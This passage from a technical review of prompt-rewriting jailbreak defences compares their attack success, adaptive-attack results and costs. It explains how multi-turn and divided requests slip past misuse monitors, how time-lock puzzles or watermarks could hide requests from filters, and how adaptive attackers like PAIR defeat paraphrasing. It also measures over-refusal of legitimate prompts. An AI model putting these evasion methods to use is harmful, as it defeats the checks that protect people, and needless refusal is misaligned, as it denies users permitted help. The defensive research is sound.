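Seven rewrites might simply have been too few, so the researchers checked whether a vote of that size could have certified a prompt as safe. If each rewrite gets a safe answer with probability $p$, all seven do so with probability $p^7$. After seven safe answers, the standard lower confidence limit for $p$ is the value that would give this result only 2.5% of the time:

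$$p^7 = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/7} \approx 0.59$$

Since 0.59 is above one half, a unanimous vote would show with 95% confidence that most rewrites of that prompt lead to safe answers. One unsafe answer among the seven would lower the limit to about 0.42, too low for a certificate. Seven copies were therefore enough to make a certificate possible. The 192 successful attacks came from prompts that still worked in most of their rewrites.

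Ji and colleagues had much better results with semantic smoothing against PAIR, possibly because PAIR tailors each prompt to a particular model, and such a prompt may depend on wording that a rewrite changes. The audit's prompts had circulated publicly, and a prompt that works for many people on several models is likely to depend less on its exact wording.

Self-Denoised Smoothing, which masks words and has the model guess them, halved Granite's attack success rate, a change far too large to be chance. It seemed to raise Phi-4's, although that change wasn't quite significant. The researchers argue that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt almost determines the masked 30%, so filling in the missing words fluently rebuilds the attack. When the model guesses wrong, part of the role may disappear, and they suggest that this is what helped Granite.

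The audit doesn't test simplification. The one prompt that Pratap and colleagues print in full is an elaborate role-play, so at least some of their prompts have wrappers that a simplifier is meant to remove. Requests without wrappers are even harder to defend against, and a filter may miss them. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* that filters built from 11 language models rarely passed conspicuous attacks but often passed requests that resembled normal questions.

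### Inferring a purpose that the text doesn't state

A defender of simplification could reply that the rewriter can go beyond the literal text, inferring what the engineering question is for and stating that purpose. Pratap and colleagues recommend work in this direction, including detectors that reason about a prompt's purpose, but they didn't test any.

The reply works only if the prompt contains evidence of its purpose. Let $h$ be a harmful purpose and $b$ a benign one. By Bayes' rule,

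$$\frac{P(h \mid S)}{P(b \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid h)}{P(S \mid b)} \times \frac{P(h)}{P(b)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much more likely a malicious user is than a benign one to write this prompt. If both are equally likely to write it, the fraction is 1 and the prompt is no evidence of the user's intent. If one in 1,000 people who ask such engineering questions plans to hurt someone, a rewriter that attributed a harmful purpose to all of them would be wrong about the other 999. To do better, it needs a detail that malicious users include more often than benign ones, such as an interest in avoiding detection.

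A model can learn to use such details where they exist. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that training safety classifiers to work out intent improves their accuracy. In one method, the classifier is instructed to separate what the user literally asks for from the underlying purpose, and to distinguish prompts about a sensitive topic from prompts that enable harm. During training, another model checks whether the intent the classifier states matches a reference description of the same prompt. This would provide the accuracy check that Intention Analysis lacked.

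A defence of this kind would also need a test in which the purpose varies but the task doesn't. Otherwise, the classifier could score well by recognising dangerous topics. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) provides sets of three prompts about roughly the same task: one benign, one malicious and one *dual-use*, which could serve either purpose. A rewriter that infers purpose should describe the benign and malicious prompts differently. For the dual-use prompt, it should report that the purpose is unclear, because inventing one would make the rewrite unfaithful.

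The system still has to decide how to respond when the purpose of a request is unclear. It could judge how much damage the answer would do if misused, as OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do, but the rewrite contributes little to that decision.

### Harm divided among innocent questions

An attacker can also divide a request among several questions. For example, someone who wants to know a colleague's age without asking for it could ask when she left school and, separately, at what age pupils in her country usually leave school. Both questions are already simple, and simplifying them one at a time wouldn't reveal the aim.

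Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the harmful case in the same way. The requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ are together enough to achieve a harmful aim $h$, but no single one is:

$$\{q_1, \ldots, q_k\} \models h, \qquad q_i \not\models h \;\text{ for every } i$$

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, offer a way to measure the harm. They look at how confident an attacker is of the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after talking to the model. If the confidence rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the amount of forbidden information that has leaked is

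$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The factor $p_1$ at the front gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold.

Scoring each answer separately isn't enough. Suppose five answers each double the attacker's confidence, raising it from 0.02 to 0.64 in all. With natural logarithms, the first answer leaks only 0.03, while the five together leak 2.2. The five separate leaks add up to only about 0.86, so even a running total of the individual scores would understate the harm.

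Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence guaranteeing a limit on the expected leak must make the model less useful. Innocent users ask for many of the same facts as attackers, and the defence has to withhold some of them from everyone.

Detectors that read single prompts do poorly in practice too. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 distinguishes between prompts derived from forbidden questions and prompts derived from permitted ones on similar subjects. The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on divided requests. Training it on examples of these same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

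### Reading the whole conversation

The natural remedy is to give the simplifier the whole conversation and have it state what the answers reveal when combined. In the example of the colleague, it would report that the user can now work out her age. No published defence seems to do exactly this, but several monitors judge a user's messages together, and their results indicate what such a defence would need.

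The least encouraging result comes from the audit. Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 conversations in which an attack was spread over four turns. The overall ASR was 42.1%, and DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message attack, gave way in 75.7% of its conversations. Their monitor gave turn $i$ a score $\ell_i$, positive if the turn looked more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation, and kept a running total that could not fall below zero:

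$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

The monitor raised an alarm when the total of its scores reached a threshold. Statisticians have proved that this rule detects a change about as quickly as possible, provided that the scores tend to rise after the change. In these attacks each turn was polite and looked harmless, so there was nothing to add to the total, and the monitor flagged only 12.11% of the successful attacks.

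The monitor also flagged 15.1% of the conversations in which the attack failed. The researchers count these as false alarms, but the conversations appear to have been attempted attacks, so some of the flags may have been correct. A keyword search scored the turns in half of the records, and a language model scored them in the other half. The paper combines the two sets of results, so its figures don't show how well a monitor based only on a language model would have done.

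Other monitors have done far better. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 set-ups on about 6,200 records of agents at work, including harmless tasks for comparison. The best set-up for divided requests had an AUC of 0.95. It judged what the agent was doing rather than only what the user had written, which makes sense because the separate pieces come together in the agent's actions. They could also come together in a chatbot's answers.

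The monitors were less good at timing their alarms. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as useful only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. By that standard, every monitor did poorly on divided requests. A late alarm comes after the user already has the information, and an early one interrupts people who have done nothing wrong. A simplifier that reads the conversation would also have to decide after every message whether to intervene.

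It would also need a memory that works across conversations. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with a smaller judge it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Storing the most suspicious prompts works better than storing the most recent ones, which an attacker can push out of the memory with harmless questions. Many harmless questions still made false alarms much more common.

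This kind of memory depends on a stable account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal defender that knows every request the service has received and exactly what each answer provides. If the requests come from accounts that the service can't connect, the defender can't tell from this record whether one attacker is combining the answers or several strangers sent the requests separately. Sun and colleagues conclude that the service needs something from outside the record, such as reliable proof of identity, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. Improving the simplifier would not provide any of these.

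### Text that the rewriter cannot read

Encoding a harmful request creates a different problem, because the rewriter may not be able to decode it. SRD-GUARD's results on a cipher attack suggest that a strong rewriter can often decode requests that small scoring models can't, but there are theoretical arguments that no reader can decode every encoded request.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that an encoded harmful text is as harmful as the original to anyone who has the key. For any harmless-looking output, there is a code that would decode it into a harmful one. A judge that has no idea which code the user knows can't rule this out for any output, so a consistent rule must allow everything or forbid everything. The proof covers only outputs, and it assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. For prompts, Glukhov and colleagues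 argue from a classical result that no general method can determine what an arbitrary computer program will do. They acknowledge that this result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result about prompts directly. Take any source of varied, innocent prompts. Their main theorem states that there is a language model, and a way of producing harmful prompts for it, with three properties:

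1. The harmful prompts make the model behave as it would if it had received the hidden harmful request openly.
2. On nearly all innocent prompts, the model behaves normally.
3. No filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The theorem assumes that secure *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that a person can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long computation. The version in the proof dates from 1996 and asks for the value of

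$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to square $r$ and then keep squaring the result, $t$ times in all, and extra processors don't help because each step needs the previous one. If a puzzle hides the harmful request, a model with time for $t$ steps can recover it and a much faster filter can't.

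The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that any current model is like this. Its designer would have to build it to look for puzzles, solve them and follow the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a filter that uses little compute will work for every possible model. It applies only to filters that can't inspect the model's internals, so it doesn't cover defences such as SENTINEL or Anthropic's probes.

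A second theorem covers filters that may rewrite the prompt, but it needs stronger assumptions. The attacker and the model must share a secret key, and there must be a *watermark*, a hidden statistical mark in a text, that survives every edit the filter can make. The attacker watermarks an innocent-looking prompt, and the model, again specially built, responds harmfully whenever it detects the mark. Any efficient filter must then either reject the prompt or let the attack through. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark has yet been proven to survive all meaning-preserving rewriting.

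This theorem is a bigger problem for paraphrase than for simplification, because a paraphrase keeps roughly the full length and content of the prompt, which leaves room for a hidden mark. Reducing a long prompt to one short sentence leaves very little room for one.

The rewriter should not be much weaker than the target model, since it may pass on text that only the target can decode. Ball and colleagues object that if a filter is as powerful as the model, it is unclear how to make the filter itself safe. That is a serious problem if the target model may be malicious. If the target is an ordinary model that sometimes misses a disguised request, it can also serve as the rewriter, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in one of SRD-GUARD's tests. This requires at least one extra run of a large model for every prompt. Even then, the rewriter needs all the context that the target has. If the user explained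 a code three messages earlier, a rewriter that receives only the latest message lacks that explanation.

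## What rewriting costs legitimate users

A shopkeeper might ask which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI uses this as an example of a question that a model should answer, and *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) repeats it. If a simplifier removes the mention of the shop, the prompt becomes a question about how to shoplift. The system might then refuse to answer, or it might give the shopkeeper a list of techniques instead of advice on spotting thieves. Even if the answer is good, rewriting the prompt takes extra time and computation.

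The fourth premise is that legitimate prompts survive the rewriting. If they don't, users may face either of the first two problems, having a legitimate prompt refused or getting an answer to a changed one. Which is more likely depends on the text that the target model finally answers.

| Text the target model answers | Defences | Main risk for a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite | Paraphrase, SemanticSmooth, Context Filtering | The rewrite loses something the user needed |
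| The original, if it passes a check | Backtranslation, DoubtProbe, Disrupt-and-Rectify | The check wrongly fails |
| The original plus a statement of intent | Intention Analysis, SecurityLingua | The statement makes the model too cautious |
| Either one, depending on risk scores | SRD-GUARD | Any of these |

In *SecurityLingua*, a Microsoft system, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide whether to keep each word of a prompt. The system adds the kept words to the target model's instructions as a statement of what the user wants, and also passes on the original prompt unchanged. Since the small model can only keep or drop words, it can't soften a request or answer it by mistake.

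### Answers to a changed prompt

Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing ordinary instructions lowered performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Part of the loss probably came from ChatGPT answering some instructions instead of rewording them. The limit of 100 tokens on each paraphrase probably also hurt performance on long prompts.

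Wang, Bai and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 harmless prompts, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10:

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 7.36 | 6.80 |
| Paraphrase | 8.43 | 7.23 | 6.69 |
| Backtranslation | 8.60 | 7.26 | 6.34 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.35 | 5.81 | 5.89 |

On Vicuna, backtranslation scored lower than paraphrase, and without the filter for implausible inferred requests it scored only 6.11. Paraphrase changes every prompt a little, whereas backtranslation returns either the original answer or a refusal. Apart from random variation, backtranslation can therefore lose points only by refusing, so most users would notice no difference while a few would get no help. If a wrongly refused answer gets the minimum score of 1 instead of the average 6.80, backtranslation's loss of 0.46 points corresponds to refusing about 8% of the answers.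 Without the filter, it would be about 12%.

Paraphrasing did much worse in a newer comparison. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which contain words that make them look dangerous. In this table, the answer score is the average of ratings for relevance, quality and helpfulness, and refusals include partial refusals.

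| Defence | Qwen3.5-4B: refused | Answer score | Llama 3.1 8B: refused | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 76.4% | 8.0% | 76.0% |
| Paraphrase | 18.8% | 48.3% | 33.2% | 47.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 23.2% | 75.2% | 32.4% | 69.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 60.1% | 10.0% | 66.6% |
| PARDEN | 50.0% | 9.5% | 17.6% | 38.8% |

These figures can roughly separate the effect of added refusals from that of worse answers. Paraphrase added 16.4 percentage points of refusals on Qwen. Even if all those prompts had scored zero instead of 76%, they would explain only 12.5 points of the 28-point drop. The rest must come from worse answers to prompts the model did answer. By the same calculation, refusals explain at most 19 of the 29 points lost on Llama.

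The refusal figures for paraphrase are less certain than they look. On the same benchmark and the same Llama model, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that self-paraphrase reduced full refusals from 4.8% to 2.8%, and partial refusals also fell. The two papers used different judges, and small changes to the rewriter's instructions could also affect the results. Rewording a harmless question could lower refusals by removing an alarming word, or raise them by replacing it with something that sounds worse.

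### Tasks that depend on exact wording

Paraphrasing does the most damage when the right answer depends on small details. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this with GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a required format) and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models they tested.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: no defence | Self-paraphrase | Intention Analysis | Qwen2 7B: no defence | Self-paraphrase | Intention Analysis |
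|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81% | 64% | 62% | 80% | 65% | 30% |
| IFEval | 75% | 18% | 43% | 54% | 19% | 31% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 53% | 12% | 18% | 49% | 29% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro, law | 31% | 26% | 20% | 31% | 22% | 16% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 48% | 22% | 11% | 56% | 27% | 9% |

Self-paraphrase did worst on IFEval, where Llama lost three-quarters of its accuracy. A rewriter that turns "write exactly three paragraphs, all in lowercase" into "write a short piece in lowercase" keeps the topic but drops the three-paragraph requirement, which the benchmark would check. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reported a smaller loss, 29%, for the models worst affected by the defences in its benchmark.

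Intention Analysis leaves the prompt intact, so lost details can't explain its poor results. Some of its MMLU-Pro scores are close to what random guessing among ten options would give, and Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K fell from 55% to 1%. Scores this low suggest that the models were often discussing the question's intention instead of answering the question, or answering in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

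Stronger models seem to cope better. Li, Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-4 four sets of exam-style questions. Its average accuracy was 69.7% with no defence, 71.1% with Intention Analysis and 72.0% with SecurityLingua, and neither defence caused any refusals. SmoothLLM reduced the average to 58.0%. GPT-4's undefended score on GSM8K was only 50.5%, which is low for that model, so an unusual set-up may partly explain the small gains. Still, there is no sign that stating the intention did harm.

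Code, translation and worked examples are harder still for a defence that passes on only the rewrite. If a user pastes in a program with a bug, a rewriter may fix the bug, rename a variable or describe the program in words, so the target model can no longer find the bug. If the user wants a paragraph translated, paraphrasing the whole prompt changes the paragraph as well. Many prompts also include a few solved examples to show the pattern the answer should follow. Jain and colleagues suspected that paraphrasing would reduce performance more on such prompts, though they didn't test it.

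The rewriter could leave quoted text and code unchanged, but an attacker could then put a harmful request inside quotation marks, so the defence would need another way to judge quoted text. Both problems can be avoided by using the rewrite only to judge the prompt and having the model answer the original. Even a clumsy summary of a program may be enough to show that it isn't dangerous.

### Refusals on borderline prompts

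Wang, Wan and Wang measured refusals on 300 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard. The first row is calculated from the increases that they report.

| System | Uncensored Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.67% | 10.00% |
| SRD-GUARD | 8.00% | 12.00% |
| SRD-GUARD without rewrites | 8.47% | 16.50% |
| SRD-GUARD with one scorer | 37% | 50% |
| Intention Analysis | 45.67% | 38.33% |

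SRD-GUARD refused seven more prompts than undefended Llama and six more than undefended DeepSeek, differences that could be due to chance. Intention Analysis refused 120 more on Llama. Removing the rewrites from SRD-GUARD didn't reduce refusals on either model, so the rewriting itself doesn't seem to have caused extra refusals for legitimate users on these prompts. The choice of scorers affected refusals far more.

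In a separate comparison, the over-refusal rate (ORR) was 24% with one rewrite, 16% with three, 8% with five and 12% with seven. Wang, Wan and Wang don't explain the fall, which is unexpected because a single high-scoring rewrite is enough to block a prompt, so extra rewrites should lead to more blocking. They chose five rewrites, which had the lowest rate of the settings they compared, so the true rate for new prompts may be somewhat above 8%.

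### Why the benchmark doesn't describe ordinary traffic

Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench in four steps:

1. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote about 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrote each one into five harmless prompts that still looked harmful.
3. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the results, and a majority had to find a prompt safe. This produced 80,000 prompts.
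4. For the hard subset, the researchers kept around 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

The last step selects for refusal, so the rates on the hard subset are necessarily high. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the selection amplifies the results, and consider the full set a better guide to normal use. But every prompt in the full set is derived from a harmful one, and Cui and colleagues note that randomly chosen natural prompts rarely lead to refusals.

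Some refusals on the hard subset may also be correct. The researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the judges are actually harmful. At that rate, 80,000 prompts would include about 1,440 harmful ones, more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset. Several models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one, so mislabelled prompts may be more common in the hard subset than in the full set.

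Suppose a service receives a million legitimate prompts and 1% of them are of this hard kind. Based on the figures for Llama, the model would refuse about 567 of those 10,000 prompts with no defence, 800 with SRD-GUARD and 4,567 with Intention Analysis. SRD-GUARD would add about 233 refusals and Intention Analysis about 4,000.

The other 990,000 prompts could matter more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested models on safe questions from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations with real users. Llama 3.1 8B fully refused 1.6% of them without a defence, 5.1% with self-paraphrase and 9.1% with Intention Analysis. At those rates, Intention Analysis would add about 74,000 refusals among the ordinary prompts, far more than among the hard ones. The effect varies a lot between models. Intention Analysis raised the rate only from 2.0% to 2.8% on Mistral 7B, but from 1.6% to 14.2% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

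Wang, Wan and Wang tested over-refusal only on OR-Bench-Hard, so SRD-GUARD's over-refusal rate on ordinary prompts is unknown. Yin and colleagues tested DoubtProbe on both ordinary and borderline prompts. It wrongly flagged 2.2% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval and 1.6% of the OR-Bench prompts they used. The rate on borderline prompts is good, but a 2.2% rate on ordinary prompts would still mean 22,000 wrongly flagged in every million.

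### Context that changes the right answer

OR-Bench also provides little evidence about users whose circumstances make a request legitimate. Its designers told Mixtral to avoid fictional settings and words such as "legal" and "safe". Many of the prompts do state a legitimate aim, as Wang, Wan and Wang point out, but few include the stories or assurances that a simplifier is most likely to drop.

Suppose a nurse asks how much of a common painkiller would be dangerous for a patient with liver disease. If a simplifier drops the nurse's job, the prompt might look like a question from someone planning self-harm, and the model may refuse to answer. If it drops the liver disease, the model may give a dangerous answer, because a dose that is safe for most people could injure this patient. The experiments on repeated rewriting showed that short qualifications that affect the answer, such as the liver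 disease, are easily lost.

Only the second kind can be kept without trusting the user. A judge can see that the answer depends on the disease without knowing whether the patient exists. But the nurse's job and a security tester's claim to have the owner's permission, like the detective's role, can't be verified from the prompt.

SRD-GUARD keeps the original prompt available, but its rule for doubtful cases works against these users. Suppose the tester's full prompt gets a risk score of 3.5, and the rewrites average 5.0 because they omit the owner's permission. Because that average is higher than the original score, SRD-GUARD sends the target model the riskiest rewrite and a warning instead of the original prompt. The system is therefore more likely to remove a true explanation when that explanation does more to lower the apparent risk.

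A better system might judge the request with and without the claim. If the answer would do little harm in the wrong hands, as with the shopkeeper's question, the system can accept the claim and answer the original prompt. If the answer would be dangerous, the claim needs support from outside the prompt. A hospital that runs its own assistant could state in the system instructions that the users are clinical staff, and the rewriter could leave those instructions unchanged. A nurse using a public assistant would still have no way to prove their profession in the conversation.

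### Time and computation

Delay and computation are different costs, since running checks in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total work.

Wang, Bai and colleagues timed each defence on the harmless MT-Bench prompts, with Vicuna-13B on one graphics processor:

| Defence | Seconds per prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.56 | |
| Paraphrase | 45.42 | 9% |
| Backtranslation, stopping early | 49.86 | 20% |
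| Backtranslation | 86.91 | 109% |
| SmoothLLM, three copies | 128.12 | 208% |

Backtranslation generates a second full answer only to check whether it is a refusal. Refusals usually show in the first few words, so stopping after 20 tokens removes most of the extra time, and doing so lowered the defence success rate (DSR) against adversarial suffixes only from 98% to 96%. The user still has to wait for the whole draft and the check before seeing anything, while an undefended chatbot can show its answer as it generates it.

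Paraphrasing added little time in that test partly because GPT-3.5, running elsewhere, did the rewriting. In Mia, Wu and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing increased the average response time from 72 to 131 seconds on Qwen and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama. SmoothLLM took 825 seconds on Qwen, a reasoning model that had to generate reasoning for every copy of the prompt.

A defence can also look efficient because it refuses prompts. Intention Analysis adds a step, yet it reduced the average number of tokens on Llama from 298 to 198, most likely because refusals are short. Mia, Wu and colleagues warn against judging efficiency without usefulness for this reason. Two of their defences had low token counts but refused every safe prompt.

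SRD-GUARD makes 24 scoring calls per prompt (six texts times four scorers), whereas scoring only the original would take four. The scores are short and the four scorers can run in parallel, but the reasoning model has to finish writing the rewrites first. Wang, Wan and Wang acknowledge that this requires extra hardware. They also point out that a very small classifier can't replace the scorers if it gives only a yes or no, because the decision rules need a graded score.

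With one rewrite instead of five, the system would need only eight scoring calls. According to the earlier figures, it would stop almost as many attacks, but it would refuse three times as many legitimate prompts if the comparison of over-refusal rates is right. The main benefit of the extra rewrites may therefore be fewer refusals of legitimate prompts.

SecurityLingua adds much less overhead because its small model processes the prompt once and generates no text. It added 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per prompt on average, while SmoothLLM with ten copies added 4,260 tokens and about two seconds, or half a second when the copies were processed together. In Li, Ahn and colleagues' tests on three older models, SecurityLingua also reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 35% to 1%, so low overhead doesn't have to mean weak protection against static attacks.

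Another way to reduce the loss of answer quality is to rewrite only suspicious prompts. Jain and colleagues found that a filter for improbable text flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. If paraphrasing lowers answer quality by 10% on those and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall loss is about 1%. But the benefit depends heavily on the filter's threshold and the users' prompts. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, a filter of the same type rejected 43–45% of the Open Assistant questions. Such filters also miss the fluent attacks that simplification is meant to expose.

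## Attackers who know the prompt will be rewritten

The fifth premise is that a defence keeps working when the attacker knows about it. A static test can't check this, because its prompts were made without regard to the defence. A prompt tuned to one system often stops working after almost any change, so a rewriter can disable it without removing whatever makes such prompts dangerous. A prompt tuned to the system with the rewriter in place might still get through.

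### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. An attacker usually finds a misleading image by following the *gradient*, a calculation that shows which small pixel changes would most increase the classifier's error. Some defences clean each image before classifying it, and Jain and colleagues recount that this often stalled the attacker's search. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect *obfuscated gradients*. Misleading images still existed, but the gradient no longer pointed towards them. The search worked again once attackers changed it to account for the cleaning.

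A defence that only stalls the attack's search looks the same as one that removes the weakness when the test uses an unmodified attack. Even designers who look for the difference can miss it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, bypassed thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

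### The same attacker with and without access

Wang, Bai and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of static and adaptive attacks on rewriting defences, using PAIR for both. In the static test, PAIR revised its prompts against the undefended model, and the researchers then gave the resulting prompts to the defended system. In the adaptive test, PAIR revised its prompts against the defended system. It sent up to 60 prompts for each of the 50 harmful requests, in 20 parallel conversations of three rounds. The table gives the defence success rate (DSR).

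| Defence | GPT-3.5: static | Adaptive | Llama 2 13B: static | Adaptive | Vicuna-13B: static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 78% | 64% | 90% | 54% | 80% | 4% |
| SmoothLLM | 70% | 28% | 98% | 82% | 76% | 2% |
| Backtranslation | 88% | 76% | 98% | 94% | 94% | 56% |

Without a defence, the DSR was 36% on GPT-3.5, 64% on Llama 2 and 8% on Vicuna. These rates are the baseline for the adaptive columns because in both cases PAIR revised its prompts against the system under test. Compared with this baseline, paraphrasing raised the DSR by 28 percentage points on GPT-3.5 but did not protect the other two models. SmoothLLM helped only on Llama 2. The small drops below the baseline could be due to chance, since a single request changes the DSR by two percentage points.

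Backtranslation raised the DSR by 40 points on GPT-3.5, 30 on Llama 2 and 48 on Vicuna. A likely reason is that the attacker controls the model's answer only indirectly.

The pattern also suggests that a rewriting defence depends on the target model's own refusal training. Backtranslation's adaptive DSR was highest on Llama 2 and lowest on Vicuna, the same order as with no defence. Vicuna had no specific safety training, so an attacker who keeps revising is more likely to find a request that it will answer even in plain form. The third premise, that the target refuses the plain request, therefore matters more under repeated attack. Paraphrasing fits this pattern less well, because it did better on GPT-3.5 than on Llama 2.

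A safety-trained rewriter didn't make up for a weak target. GPT-3.5 did the paraphrasing in all three cases, but PAIR still succeeded on 96% of the requests when the target was Vicuna. The rewriter may reword a disguised request even if it would refuse to answer it.

These results probably overstate how well all the defences work. The attacker was itself a Vicuna model from 2023, and the researchers used the same generous scoring rule as in their static tests.

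### Trying again and learning from the replies

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a static one and can learn from the replies. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured these two advantages separately. They gave an attacking model, Mistral 7B, up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests and no information about which defence was in place.

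They tested three defences in this way. Self-Reminder adds a safety reminder, and spotlighting marks the user's message and tells the model to treat it as data rather than instructions. The layered defence combines the two, then has the target model review its own answer in a separate context before the user sees it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for one fixed benchmark prompt and for ten adaptive attempts, along with the share of 250 safe XSTest prompts that each system refused.

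| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B: one prompt | Ten attempts | Safe prompts refused | Llama 3.1 8B: one prompt | Ten attempts | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

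The static test understated the ASR. It also showed no real difference between Self-Reminder and spotlighting on Llama, although spotlighting failed almost twice as often as Self-Reminder against the adaptive attacker.

To separate the two advantages, the researchers repeated the attack on 100 requests to Qwen but hid the replies, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. Without a defence, it succeeded on 70 requests, compared with 72 when it could read the replies and 33 in the static test. Against the layered defence, it succeeded on 41, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the static test. Most of the increase over the static test therefore came from trying again, and the gain from reading replies was small enough to be chance. Backtranslation's fixed refusal message, which hides the reason for a refusal, would probably not have hindered this attacker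 much.

*D-Judge* (2026) targets feedback that may matter more, the attacker's scores for the model's answers. It rewrites the answers while keeping their meaning, so that the attacker's scoring model misjudges how close an attempt came to success. Against the strongest attack in its tests, it reduced the ASR from 72.2% to 17.0% even when the scoring model was told that answers might be rewritten. When the attacker kept going after receiving a top score, the ASR was 30.8%, compared with 73.0% without the defence. In the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, the attack always stopped at the first real success, which D-Judge makes harder for an automated attacker to recognise. It would probably be less effective against people, who can judge for themselves whether the answers are useful.

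Reviewing the answer contributed most of the layered defence's benefit. On Qwen, the reminder and spotlighting together had a static ASR of 18.3%, and adding the review lowered it to 9.7%. This is consistent with backtranslation's advantage over paraphrase, since both the review and backtranslation start from the answer. Both also depend on the target model's judgement, which may be why the layered defence did much better on Llama than on Qwen.

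Paraphrasing appeared only in the static test, where it reduced the ASR from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well paraphrasing would have worked over ten attempts.

### The rewriter as a second target

An attacker who knows about the rewriter $R$ can look for a prompt that gets past both models:

$$J(S_0, M(R(S))) = 1$$

Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to a rewriter can make it pass an attack through to the target model. They argued that this would be harder in practice.

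A company can make its rewriter harder to attack by keeping the parameters private. Jain and colleagues point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security this way. Attacks on text also take a lot of computation. An attack on an image classifier can succeed after a single gradient calculation, whereas the text searches of 2023 needed thousands of model evaluations. The researchers expected this to favour defences that make the search even harder, but they acknowledged that better search methods could remove the advantage.

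Both arguments are stronger for attacks that search for adversarial strings than for fluent attacks. PAIR got past the paraphrase defence without access to GPT-3.5's parameters. An attacker like this only sends prompts and reads replies, so it doesn't need to know that the system contains a rewriter. PAIR also used at most 60 prompts per request, whereas Jain and colleagues allowed their attacker 513,000 model evaluations. RePD's results fit this distinction, since its randomly varied instructions probably worked by disrupting automated searches.

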